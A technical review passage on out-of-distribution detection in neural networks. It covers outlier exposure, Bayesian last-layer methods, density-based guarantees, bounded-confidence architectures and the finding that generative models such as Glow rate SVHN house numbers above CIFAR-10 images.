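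A large and varied set of outliers can also make detection worse. *AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on 200 ImageNet classes and used the other 800 as outliers. Outlier exposure raised AUROC from 0.833 to 0.845 on new images similar to those 200 classes, but lowered it from 0.901 to 0.882 on more distant ones, such as textures. On CIFAR-10, it raised AUROC from 0.880 to 0.948 on similar images and from 0.907 to 0.960 on more distant ones.

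Wan and colleagues blame the training target, which gives every class equal probability. A school bus resembles a truck more than a cat, and training the network to rate both classes equally discards that information. They instead use the network's own prediction as the target, flattened by a temperature learned during training. This raised the 0.882 to 0.892, which is still below the result without any outliers. Their theoretical argument uses an upper bound on the gap in confidence between familiar and new inputs, but a smaller upper bound does not prove that the actual gap is smaller. A network that gave every class equal probability on all new inputs would have the lowest possible confidence on them, so any advantage of softer targets must come from how training carries over to inputs the network has not seen.

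In *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) use outliers without relying on confidence. They learn one subspace that captures the main variation in the features of familiar images and another that does the same for outliers. They score a new input by reconstructing its features from each subspace and taking the difference between the two errors.

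### Accuracy under mild shifts

Li and colleagues also object that outlier exposure makes a classifier less accurate on pictures it ought to get right. It reduced their CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by over 10% on photographs of the same classes from two other collections, STL-10 and CINIC-10, and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains CIFAR-10 pictures with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and snow. Their explanation is that the penalty trains the network to be uncertain over a large set of inputs, and the effect spreads to unusual pictures of familiar classes.

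Li and colleagues also report a significant loss of accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The loss was much smaller in other experiments. Wan and colleagues, using the same type of network and the same outliers, measured a drop from 95.06% to 94.63%. Neither they nor Hendrycks and colleagues tested accuracy on shifted images, so their results do not contradict the larger loss there. A good score on the ordinary test set is therefore no evidence that outlier exposure is harmless.

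### Outliers generated by optimal transport

Suitable outliers are not always available. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting faults in industrial machines from their sound, where recordings of normal operation are plentiful but faults are rare and varied. Tang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples Against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, instead generate outliers from the training images.

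Their method first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code (256 numbers for CIFAR-10) and rebuilds the image from it. It then computes an optimal transport map, which moves a uniform distribution onto the codes of the training images, with an equal share for each, in the way that minimizes the average squared distance moved. This divides the space into cells, one per image.

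At the border between two cells, the destination jumps from one code to another. Tang and colleagues keep the 10% of borders where the two codes point in the most different directions. For each, they take a weighted average of the two codes and turn it back into an image, which may look like a mixture of a dog and a cat. These mixtures make up half of every training batch, and the classifier is trained to give all classes equal probability on them. Classifiers trained on mixtures made without using the borders were more confident on new inputs than those trained on the border mixtures.

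The table shows average confidence for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with the error rate on CIFAR-10 in the last row.

| New inputs | Normal | CEDA | ACET | Outlier exposure | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 84% | 72% | 82% | 56% | 13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86% | 80% | 82% | 81% | 65% |
| Classroom photographs | 77% | 61% | 65% | 69% | 30% |
| Textures | 86% | 72% | 79% | 68% | 49% |
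| Optimized noise | 99% | 43% | 10% | 91% | 26% |
| *Error rate* | 5.79% | 8.55% | 6.87% | 6.80% | 7.52% |

The ACET figure for SVHN is hard to reconcile with the 26% that Hein and colleagues reported. Both groups used residual networks, so some other difference in training probably has a large effect, and the comparison may understate how well the older methods work.

Lower confidence on new inputs did not always improve detection. On CIFAR-100, confidence was 21 percentage points lower than with normal training, yet AUROC fell from 0.884 to 0.872. Confidence must also have fallen on enough familiar images to cancel the gain. On SVHN, AUROC improved from 0.913 to 0.998.

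The network trained with Tang and colleagues' method made about 30% more errors on CIFAR-10 than the normal one, although they write that the method does not sacrifice accuracy. On ImageNet the error rate rose from 23.9% to 26.4%, and detection improved modestly. FPR@95 fell from 52.8% to 49.2% on new plant and animal photographs but rose slightly on textures.

Tang and colleagues also treat the corrupted pictures in CIFAR-10-C as new inputs, and consider the drop in average confidence on them from 93% to 71% a success. Li and colleagues used the same pictures to test whether a classifier still recognizes a cat in fog. Lower confidence is appropriate if the network misclassifies more of these pictures, but Tang and colleagues do not report its accuracy on them.

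## Classifiers built so that confidence is bounded far from the data

The theorem of Hein and colleagues holds for almost any weights, so ruling out certainty far from the data requires a different kind of model. The proof relies on logits that grow linearly with distance and on a softmax that turns a single set of logits directly into the final probabilities. Several groups have built classifiers without one of these properties.

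### Averaging over the last layer's weights

Ordinary training produces one value for each weight, even if other values would fit the data almost as well. A Bayesian network keeps a probability distribution over the weights and averages the resulting predictions. Doing this for every layer takes a lot of computation. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that a distribution over the last layer alone is enough to stop the confidence of a two-class ReLU network from approaching 100% far from the training data.

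The last-layer Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and places a Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights, centered on their trained values. The Gaussian is narrower where the training loss curves more sharply around those values. A weight therefore has a small variance if changing it slightly would make the network fit the data much worse. The variance is larger when the loss is less sensitive to the weight, up to a limit set by the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data.

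With two classes, a network needs only one logit, which is positive for one class and negative for the other. Uncertain weights make this logit uncertain too. If it has mean m and variance v, a standard approximation gives

confidence ≈ σ(|m| / √(1 + πv/8))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). With v = 0, this is the ordinary softmax confidence. The sign of m still decides the class, so accuracy stays the same.

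Far along a ray, the features that feed the last layer grow in proportion to the scale a. The logit is a weighted sum of these features, so its mean and standard deviation also grow in proportion to a. Suppose the mean is 2a and the variance is a². The fraction in the formula then approaches 2/√(π/8), or about 3.19, and confidence levels off near 96%.

Far from the data, sets of weights drawn from the Gaussian act like an ensemble whose members each predict a class with full confidence but do not all predict the same class. In this example, the exact average tends to 97.7%, the share of draws with a positive logit, so the formula's 96% is a slight underestimate.

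The limit can be below 100% and still be high. The theorem only guarantees that it is at most σ(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the trained weight vector and λ is the variance in the direction where the Gaussian is narrowest. A wider prior lowers confidence far from the data, but also on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues chose a width that kept confidence high on familiar images and low on noise. In a test with two easily confused CIFAR-10 classes, confidence fell from 98.9% to 50.6% on noise images scaled by 100, and from 96.3% to 76.4% on familiar images.

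The theorem does not cover more than two classes, but they also tried the method on networks with ten:

| Training data | New inputs | Confidence, normal | Confidence, Laplace | AUROC, normal | AUROC, Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise × 2,000 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 62.5% | 45.9% | 0.958 | 0.964 |
| MNIST | Noise × 2,000 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 0.001 | 0.096 |
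| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 66.3% | 56.0% | 0.974 | 0.982 |

On CIFAR-10, the method improved detection of distant noise from much worse than chance to perfect. On MNIST it hardly helped, so "fixes" in the paper's title is too strong. A Laplace approximation over all the layers lowered confidence on the MNIST noise to 55.6% and raised AUROC to 0.973, but it took 21.5 seconds to classify the test set, compared with 0.9 for the last-layer version and 0.4 for the original network.

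### Variance that grows faster than the logit

Confidence plateaus because the logit's standard deviation grows only as fast as its mean. A second paper by Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, makes the standard deviation grow faster by adding a random function to each logit. The function averages to zero, so it adds variance without changing the mean logits.

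The function is a weighted sum of infinitely many ReLU units. With one input x, a unit that switches on at the point c outputs nothing before c and x − c after it. Each unit has its own independent random weight, so the variances add up. With units spaced evenly from zero outward, the total is proportional to

∫ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

where the integral runs from 0 to x. If there were only finitely many units, all of them would eventually be on, and the variance would grow only as x². With infinitely many, new units keep switching on as x increases. A mirror-image set covers negative inputs, and for images the method averages the variance over all the pixel values.

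In the example above, suppose the extra variance is 0.01a³:

| Scale a | Fixed weights | Gaussian last layer | With the extra variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 84% | 84% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | over 99.99% | 96% | 91% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 96% | 72% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% | 96% | 58% |

The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation now eventually shrinks as 1/√a, so confidence falls to 50%. The theorem for a network with C classes is that every class probability tends to 1/C along every ray from the origin, if the probabilities are computed with the same kind of approximation.

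The extra variance is tiny near the origin, where the method assumes the training data lie, so it barely changes predictions on familiar images. But it also does little to reduce confidence on new images that are not far from the origin. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore applied the same construction to the values in the hidden layers, where a new image may be farther from the familiar ones than it is in pixel space.

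The comparison used FPR@95, averaged over five sets of new inputs. On CIFAR-10, it was 38.9% for an ordinary network, 29.8% for the last-layer Laplace approximation and 29.6% with the extension. Tuning the extension on noise images as well as familiar ones lowered it to 24.2%. On MNIST, the extension reduced it much more, from 24.8% for the Laplace approximation to 3.9%, without tuning on noise images.

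Tuning on noise made calibration on familiar data slightly worse. Tuning on small ImageNet photographs, which are closer to the training data, made it worse still but improved detection further. A single number in each layer scales that layer's extra variance, so raising it to detect an unfamiliar image also raises the uncertainty about any familiar image nearby.

### What more training data does to the uncertainty

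Li and colleagues object that Bayesian methods don't measure whether an input is novel. The distribution over the weights expresses epistemic uncertainty about which classifier is right. With unlimited data, they argue, this uncertainty would vanish, but novel inputs could still occur.

In one experiment, a classifier with a last-layer Laplace approximation sorted images into airplanes, dogs and trucks, using features from a network trained on ImageNet. As training images were added, the distribution over the classifier's weights narrowed and it got worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs, until its performance was close to that of a classifier with fixed weights.

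This follows from the formula for confidence, because each training example adds to the curvature of the loss. In directions that the data cover well, the variance is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples. With four times as much data, the variance in the example would be about a²/4 instead of a², and confidence would level off at 99.8% instead of 96%. With a hundred times as much data, it would level off at a value indistinguishable from 100%.

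Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Pointwise confidence estimation in the non-linear ℓ²-regularized least squares*, proved a similar result for networks that predict a number. They bound how far a prediction can stray from its average over the random noise in the training targets. The bound is wide for inputs unlike the training data, but its main part shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. A hundred times as much data would make the bound about ten times narrower, even for an input that is still just as unlike the training data.

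The objection applies only partly to the infinite-feature extension. The extension's extra variance comes from the prior and is close to zero at the training data, so more data of the same kind hardly reduce it. The guarantee of uniform confidence very far from the training data therefore still holds. But the objection still seems right for a picture of a new kind of animal, where the extra variance may be small.

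### Mixing the classifier with two density models

Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, leave the logits as they are and change what happens after the softmax. They fit one density model to familiar images, p_in, and another to outliers, p_out. If s_y(x) is the softmax probability of class y and there are K classes, the final probability is

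p(y|x) = (s_y(x) × p_in(x) + (1/K) × p_out(x)) / (p_in(x) + p_out(x))

This is a weighted average of the classifier's own probability and 1/K, here with familiar images and outliers assumed equally common. Where p_in is much larger, the classifier's answer passes through almost unchanged. Where p_out is much larger, the result is close to uniform. The order of the classes never changes, so the averaging itself costs no accuracy. The formula also implies an upper bound:

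p(y|x) ≤ (1/K) × (1 + (K − 1) × p_in(x) / p_out(x))

With ten classes, if an image's outlier density is a hundred times its familiar density, its confidence is at most 10.9%.

The guarantee requires p_in / p_out, the ratio of the familiar-data density to the outlier density, to fall to zero far from the data. Meinke and Hein build each density from 100 Gaussians in pixel space and make every outlier Gaussian at least twice as wide as the widest familiar one. Wider Gaussians fall off more slowly, so the ratio eventually falls to zero. For any chosen margin, their theorem gives an explicit distance beyond which confidence is within that margin of uniform.

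The change can be very abrupt in high dimensions. For example, suppose one bump of each kind has the same center in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, and their widths are 1 and 2. At the center, the narrow bump's density is 2³⁰⁷² times the wide bump's. At a distance r from the center, this ratio is divided by exp(3r²/8). It drops from more than 1,000 at r = 75.2 to less than 1/1,000 at r = 75.5, so the classifier's own confidence is replaced by near-uniform confidence within a distance of 0.3.

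Meinke and Hein also bound the confidence of every image within a certain radius of a given one. Around each of 200 noise images, they computed the largest region in which their ten-class models could not exceed 11% confidence. They then searched those regions for the image that gave each competing method the highest confidence. These are the AUROC results for CIFAR-10:

| New inputs | Ordinary network | Outlier exposure | Meinke and Hein |
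|---|---|---|---|
| Worst noise found in the regions | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | 0.958 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.953 | 0.942 |

ACET, which also trains against a search of this kind, reached 0.999 on the worst noise but has no proven guarantee. Meinke and Hein's model was certain to get a perfect score because it has a guarantee in the regions tested. The experiment still shows how badly the other detectors can fail in those regions.

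On ordinary new images, the model did slightly worse than outlier exposure. Both methods trained on outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, and the part of Meinke and Hein's loss that trains the classifier is essentially the outlier exposure loss if the density models are removed, so the outliers probably explain most of the improvement over an ordinary network. The model's classification error was 5.8%, compared with 5.6% for the ordinary network and 4.7% for outlier exposure.

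The proof depends on the density models being simple. Meinke and Hein chose Gaussians over more powerful generative models because they could not control how those models behave far from the data.

### An extra class that outgrows the others

An extra class for "anything else" does not provide a guarantee by itself. If its logit grows linearly like the others, one of the familiar classes can still have the steepest slope. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, give the extra class a logit that grows faster:

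familiar class k: w_k · G(x) + b_k

extra class: w · G(x)² + b

G(x) is the list of features that feeds the last layer, and each feature is squared separately. Every weight in w must be positive, so the extra logit grows quadratically if any feature grows linearly. Rashid and colleagues prove that no familiar class can then approach 100% confidence as an input moves away from the training data. For ReLU networks, they also prove that the extra class becomes the most probable one along almost every ray.

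The second proof assumes that no two features change at the same rate in any region of the network. If the features are direct outputs of ReLU units, the assumption fails whenever two of them are off, since both then stay at zero. But the proof seems to need only one feature that keeps growing. If none grows, all the logits are eventually constant, so confidence in a familiar class cannot approach 100% anyway.

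The theorem does not specify how far from the data the extra class takes over. Suppose that at scale a, one familiar class has a logit of 2a, the other familiar classes have logits of zero, and the extra class has a logit of 0.01a² − 5. At a scale of 100, the familiar class has a logit of 200 and the extra class has 95, so confidence in the familiar class is almost exactly 100%. The extra class does not overtake it until the scale exceeds 202. Training on outliers affects how soon this happens, and Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 outlier images.

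They measured FPR@95 on noise images multiplied by 10,000, and also on ordinary new inputs, averaged over six test sets. These are the results for networks trained from scratch:

| Method | CIFAR-10, distant noise | CIFAR-10, ordinary inputs | CIFAR-100, ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 51.1% | 77.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 100.0% | 11.7% | 60.2% |
| Plain extra class | 20.0% | 5.7% | 27.5% |
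| Extra class with squared features | 0.0% | 6.0% | 25.9% |

The 20% for the plain extra class is an average over five runs with a wide margin of error, which is consistent with one run failing completely and the other four succeeding. Squaring the features makes the classifier succeed reliably far from the training data. The two versions performed about equally well on ordinary inputs, so the gain there comes from the extra class and the outliers used to train it.

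### Layer normalization bounds the logits

Layer normalization, which many networks already use, breaks the theorem's assumptions. For each input separately, it subtracts the mean of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. Rashid and colleagues point out that this bounds the logits computed from the normalized values, however large the input. Batch normalization does not bound them, because it rescales every new input by averages computed from the training data.

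Bounded logits can still produce very high confidence. Suppose normalization turns a layer's 512 values into a vector of length √512, or about 22.6. If this vector feeds directly into the logits of two classes whose weight vectors differ by a vector of length 1, the logits can differ by as much as 22.6, and confidence can exceed 99.9999999%. Confidence cannot reach 100%, but the gap is too small to matter for any practical threshold.

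Normalization also removes most of the information about distance. Far along a ray, the values in a ReLU layer grow in proportion to the input's scale, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels that growth. A noise image multiplied by a million therefore gets nearly the same prediction, with nearly the same confidence, as the same image multiplied by a thousand.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyzes infinitely wide, fully connected networks that predict a number and are trained to convergence on squared error. Its theorems concern the network's output averaged over random starting weights. Without layer normalization, for some training sets, this average grows without limit as the input moves away from the training data. With one normalization layer anywhere in the network, the average stays within a bound that depends on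 the training data.

The printed bound grows with the square root of the largest training target. This must be wrong, because multiplying every target by 4 multiplies the average prediction by 4 but only doubles the bound. The same argument, carried through correctly, gives a bound proportional to the largest target, so the conclusion still holds. The training process matters too. Ziomek and colleagues show that no single bound covers all the networks with layer normalization that fit a training set equally well.

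They tested ordinary networks of finite width on a set of 45,730 proteins, using them to predict a measure of structural similarity. The training set contained only proteins with a surface area below a cutoff. On larger proteins, networks with layer normalization explained 50% of the variation, compared with 31% for a network without it. On proteins below the cutoff, the figures were about 60% and 58%. Layer normalization also improved predictions of people's ages from photographs when the test set contained ethnic groups missing from the training data.

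These results show better predictions on unfamiliar inputs, which is different from detecting that the inputs are unfamiliar. Ziomek and colleagues caution that a stable prediction may be wrong, for example if the true trend continues in a straight line. They did not measure the confidence of classifiers.

### Distant noise and nearby photographs

A guarantee that applies only far from the training data gives little assurance about inputs such as a photograph of an unfamiliar animal. Rashid and colleagues also tested a method that fits a density model to the features of a trained network. It accepted none of the distant noise on any of the five datasets, but for CIFAR-10 it accepted 38.0% of ordinary new inputs, compared with 6.0% for their extra class.

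Unfamiliar inputs can have features close to those of the training data. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The features of the dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of the cats, probably because training had never required the network to distinguish the two. A detector based on distance between features reached an AUROC of only 0.537.

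If a dog and a cat have identical features, any method that uses only those features must treat them identically. This applies to the last-layer Laplace approximation and to the extra class with squared features, regardless of what they guarantee far from the training data. Training on outliers can change the features themselves, which may be why it helps so much on ordinary test sets.

Meinke and Hein avoid this limit because their density models work on pixels, but simple bump-shaped densities in pixel space cannot easily separate one kind of photograph from another. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on CIFAR-10, their model's AUROC was 0.802, compared with 0.786 for an ordinary network and 0.816 for outlier exposure, which gives no guarantee far from the training data.

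## The image model that rated house numbers above its own training data

Meinke and Hein avoided powerful generative models. A year earlier, Nalisnick and colleagues had measured how such models behave on unfamiliar photographs. They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and computed its likelihoods for the house numbers in SVHN. On average, Glow gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than it gave CIFAR-10's test photographs, or even the photographs it was trained on.

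### How a flow computes a likelihood

Glow is a normalizing flow, a generative model that converts an image x into an equally long list of numbers z = f(x) through a series of invertible steps. Training adjusts the steps so that the lists for training images resemble draws from a standard Gaussian, whose density is easy to compute. Running the steps backward on random Gaussian draws produces new images.

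The likelihood comes from the change-of-variables formula:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of z under the Gaussian. The second is the log of the factor by which f scales a tiny volume around x. That factor is the absolute value of the determinant of ∂f/∂x, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input.

Suppose a single brightness value x follows a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The function f(x) = (x − 0.5) / 0.1 turns it into a standard Gaussian and stretches every interval tenfold. At x = 0.6, f(x) is 1 and the standard Gaussian density is 0.242, so the density of x is 0.242 × 10 = 2.42. The natural logs of the two factors are −1.42 and 2.30, which add up to a log density of 0.88.

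The stretch in this example is the same everywhere, but Glow can stretch the space around one image more than around another. Each of its coupling layers splits the values into two halves, a and b. It leaves b as it is and replaces a with

a × exp(s(b)) + t(b)

where neural networks compute s and t. Because b is still available afterward, the layer is easy to invert by computing s(b) and t(b) again, subtracting the shift and dividing by the scale. The log of its volume change is just the sum of the entries of s(b). Between the coupling layers, 1 × 1 convolutions mix the channels at each position with a fixed matrix, so that different values end up in each half. Their volume change depends only on the trained weights and is the same for every image.

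### A gap of 3,300 bits

Nalisnick and colleagues report averages in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. Multiplying by the number of values in an image (3,072 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, 784 for the grayscale sets) gives the bits for the whole image. Their Glow model was smaller than the original so that it would fit on one GPU, but it modeled CIFAR-10 nearly as well, at 3.46 bits per dimension compared with 3.35 for the original.

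| Glow trained on | Scored images | Bits per dimension | Bits per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 | 10,402 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 | 10,641 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 | 7,339 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 | 2,275 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 | 2,319 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 | 1,437 |

The gap between CIFAR-10's test images and SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image, a likelihood ratio of about 10⁹⁹⁴ in favor of SVHN. An ideal compression scheme built on this model would store the average SVHN house number in 31% less space than the average CIFAR-10 photograph of an animal or vehicle. Histograms showed that the whole SVHN distribution was shifted toward higher likelihood, so the gap was not caused by a few extreme images.

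Glow trained on CelebA also gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to celebrity faces. Glow trained on ImageNet gave higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet itself. The margin was large for SVHN and modest for the other two.

The inversion occurs in only one direction. Glow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, and Glow trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST lower likelihood than MNIST. A likelihood threshold would therefore flag a picture of a dog given to a model trained on house numbers, but would miss a house number if the model had been trained on CIFAR-10.

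House numbers take few bits to encode under either model. The model trained on SVHN encoded them at 2.057 bits per dimension, and the model trained on CIFAR-10 used only about 1,020 more bits per image. That is less than a third of the difference in bits per image between SVHN and CIFAR-10 under the CIFAR-10 model.

Images with no content received the highest likelihoods. A uniform mid-gray image scored 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, or about 1,800 bits in total, and an all-black image scored 0.339 under the FashionMNIST model. Random images scored 15.773 under the CIFAR-10 model, almost twice the 8 bits per dimension of a model that treats all pixel values as equally likely. Low likelihood was thus a good sign of noise, but the models assigned very smooth images higher likelihoods than their training data.

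### The same inversion in other models

Nalisnick and colleagues repeated both tests with two other kinds of generative model. A PixelCNN predicts each pixel value from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder (VAE) compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it, and its likelihood must be approximated. Both models gave higher likelihood to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, and to MNIST than to FashionMNIST. PixelCNN has no volume term, so the way flows compute likelihood cannot fully explain the inversion.

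Two other groups found the CIFAR-10 inversion at about the same time. In *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) tried to separate CIFAR-10 from SVHN using Glow likelihoods and got an AUROC of 0.075, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Hendrycks and colleagues got 0.158 with PixelCNN++, a refined version of PixelCNN.

Hendrycks and colleagues then applied outlier exposure to the generative model. They continued training it with a penalty that fell to zero only when an outlier's negative log-likelihood exceeded a familiar image's by a set margin. This raised AUROC on SVHN to 0.758, and the average over eight kinds of new input from 0.658 to 0.837. Their classifier trained with outliers averaged 0.978, so the generative model was still worse at detecting new inputs, even with outlier exposure.

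Later work has mostly confirmed the inversion. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reproduced it with PixelCNN++ and attributed it to background statistics. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, used a newer flow called ResFlow:

| Trained on | New inputs | AUROC of likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 |
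| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.028 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.016 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.979 |

The SVHN results are as lopsided as they were in 2018, but the inversion between clothing and digits no longer appears. Kim and Yoon enlarged the grayscale images to 32 × 32 pixels and copied them into three color channels, which may have affected this result. Choi and colleagues had already found only a mild inversion on this pair using a VAE, with an AUROC of 0.423. The inversion between clothing and digits seems to depend more on the choice of model than the one between CIFAR-10 and SVHN does.

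Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also show the inversion. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained one on CIFAR-10, and it gave SVHN higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. When they trained it on the features of a CIFAR-10 classifier instead of on pixels, likelihood separated the two datasets much better. This approach has the weakness that Li and colleagues demonstrated with the overlapping features of cats and dogs.

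### Ruling out simple causes

To find the cause, Nalisnick and colleagues computed the two terms of Glow's likelihood separately. The Gaussian term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term was much higher for SVHN and outweighed that difference.

This made the volume term the obvious suspect. Maximizing it during training also rewards the model for being sensitive to small changes in the input, whereas many older training methods penalize such sensitivity. To test its role, they trained a version of Glow whose coupling layers only shift values and never scale them. The log volume change is then

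H × W × Σ log |det U_k|

where H and W are the image's height and width, and U_k is the matrix of the k-th 1 × 1 convolution. It is the same for every image, so it cannot favor one dataset. SVHN still received higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images. In this version the difference has to come from the Gaussian term, which means that the flow maps house numbers closer to the center of the Gaussian than CIFAR-10 photographs. Choi and colleagues infer the same about ordinary Glow from the inversion alone, but that doesn't follow if the volume term varies.

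Glow's published code limits the scaling factors with a sigmoid, so a coupling layer can shrink volumes but not expand them. Nalisnick and colleagues found that this did not remove the inversion either.

SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout training, so overtraining was not the cause and stopping earlier would not have helped.

They also trained five Glow models from different starting points and averaged their likelihoods, but the gap barely changed. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because the log of an average of five likelihoods is at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, below the highest of the five. When the likelihoods differ by hundreds of bits, the highest one almost entirely determines the average. Averaging could not have closed a gap of 3,300 bits unless all five models gave SVHN much lower likelihood than the single model had.

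### The variance argument

Nalisnick and colleagues explain the inversion with an approximation. Take an image x₀ near the center of the data and approximate the log-likelihood around it by a quadratic function:

log p(x) ≈ log p(x₀) + g · (x − x₀) + ½ (x − x₀)ᵀ H (x − x₀)

Here g is the gradient of the log-likelihood at x₀, and H is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the log-likelihood curves. Now average both sides over SVHN, average them over CIFAR-10, and subtract. The constant term cancels. If x₀ is the average image of both datasets, the gradient term averages to zero for each of them. Only the curvature term is left:

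average for SVHN − average for CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ Tr(H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR))

Each Σ is a covariance matrix, with the variances of the pixel values on its diagonal and their covariances elsewhere. If we ignore the covariances, the trace becomes a sum over pixel values of the log-likelihood's curvature times the difference in variance between the datasets. The curvature is negative where the log-likelihood curves downward, as it does around a peak, so the dataset with the smaller variance has the higher average likelihood.

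For the constant-volume version of Glow, they derive a curvature of −α² for each color channel, where α depends only on the weights of the 1 × 1 convolutions. The other ingredient is the variance of each channel, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the variances added up over all 1,024 positions:

| Color channel | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 61.9 | 49.6 | 12.3 |
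| Second | 59.2 | 52.7 | 6.5 |
| Third | 68.1 | 53.6 | 14.5 |

With a standard Gaussian, the predicted gap in average log-likelihood is

½ (12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²)

Squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts a higher likelihood for SVHN whatever the weights are. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. The square root of the three channels' summed variances gives the typical distance from the average image, which is 12.5 for SVHN and 13.8 for CIFAR-10.

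The argument fits several of their other results. Swapping the two datasets changes the sign of every difference, which matches the normal ordering under a model trained on SVHN. The sign does not depend on the weights, so it makes sense that neither an ensemble nor earlier stopping helped. ImageNet has the largest variance of the color datasets and SVHN the smallest, which agrees with the order of their likelihoods under the ImageNet model.

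To test the argument, the researchers moved every pixel value closer to the middle value of 128, which makes an image grayer and reduces the variance. The likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images rose, as predicted. But graying also shrinks the differences between neighboring pixels, so the test cannot show that the lower variance of individual pixels caused the rise.

### How far the approximation can be trusted

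Nalisnick and colleagues call the approximation crude. A quadratic function is accurate only close to x₀, but the formula applies it to entire datasets. The average images of the two datasets also differ, by up to 38 on the 256-level scale.

The derivation also treats the shifts in the coupling layers as if they had no effect on the curvature. But a neural network computes each shift from the other half of the values, so the shifts change with the image and add a term to the curvature that could have either sign. This term is zero if the flow maps x₀ exactly to the center of the Gaussian, but nothing guarantees that it does. The claim that the result holds "whatever the weights are" is therefore too strong, even for the constant-volume version. The formula doesn't apply to ordinary Glow, where the volume term also contributes to the curvature.

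Ignoring the covariances may be the most serious simplification, because neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values. A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If we modeled CIFAR-10 with a separate Gaussian for every pixel value and assumed equal means, SVHN's smaller variances would give it a log-likelihood about 385 bits per image higher than CIFAR-10's. Ordinary Glow also gave SVHN the higher likelihood, but the gap was more than eight times as large.

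An experiment by Kim and Yoon is harder to reconcile with the variance argument. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and added faint Gaussian noise to the SVHN images, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The detector failed without noise, but AUROC rose rapidly toward 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. Even their strongest noise, with a standard deviation of 0.02, adds only about 0.4 to each of SVHN's channel variances. The first channel's variance would rise from 49.6 to 50.0, still far below CIFAR-10's 61.9, and the average image would stay the same. By the variance argument, the noisy house numbers should still have had higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs.

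So pixel variance can correctly predict which images the model rates higher, even if the model responds mainly to something else. Later papers look for other explanations. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (Osada, Takahashi and Nishide, 2024) examines image complexity, and *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) examines the built-in tendencies of flows.

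### WAIC, an ensemble score that failed to replicate

Choi and colleagues suspected that the high likelihood of house numbers was partly an error that would differ from one trained model to the next. They therefore trained five models and penalized disagreement among them, using a score based on the Watanabe-Akaike information criterion, or WAIC:

WAIC(x) = average of log p(x) over the models − variance of log p(x) over the models

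An image scores well only if the models give it high likelihood and also agree about it. The variance measures epistemic uncertainty. These are the AUROC results for Glow models trained on CIFAR-10:

| New inputs | Likelihood, one model | WAIC, five models |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.075 | 1.000 |
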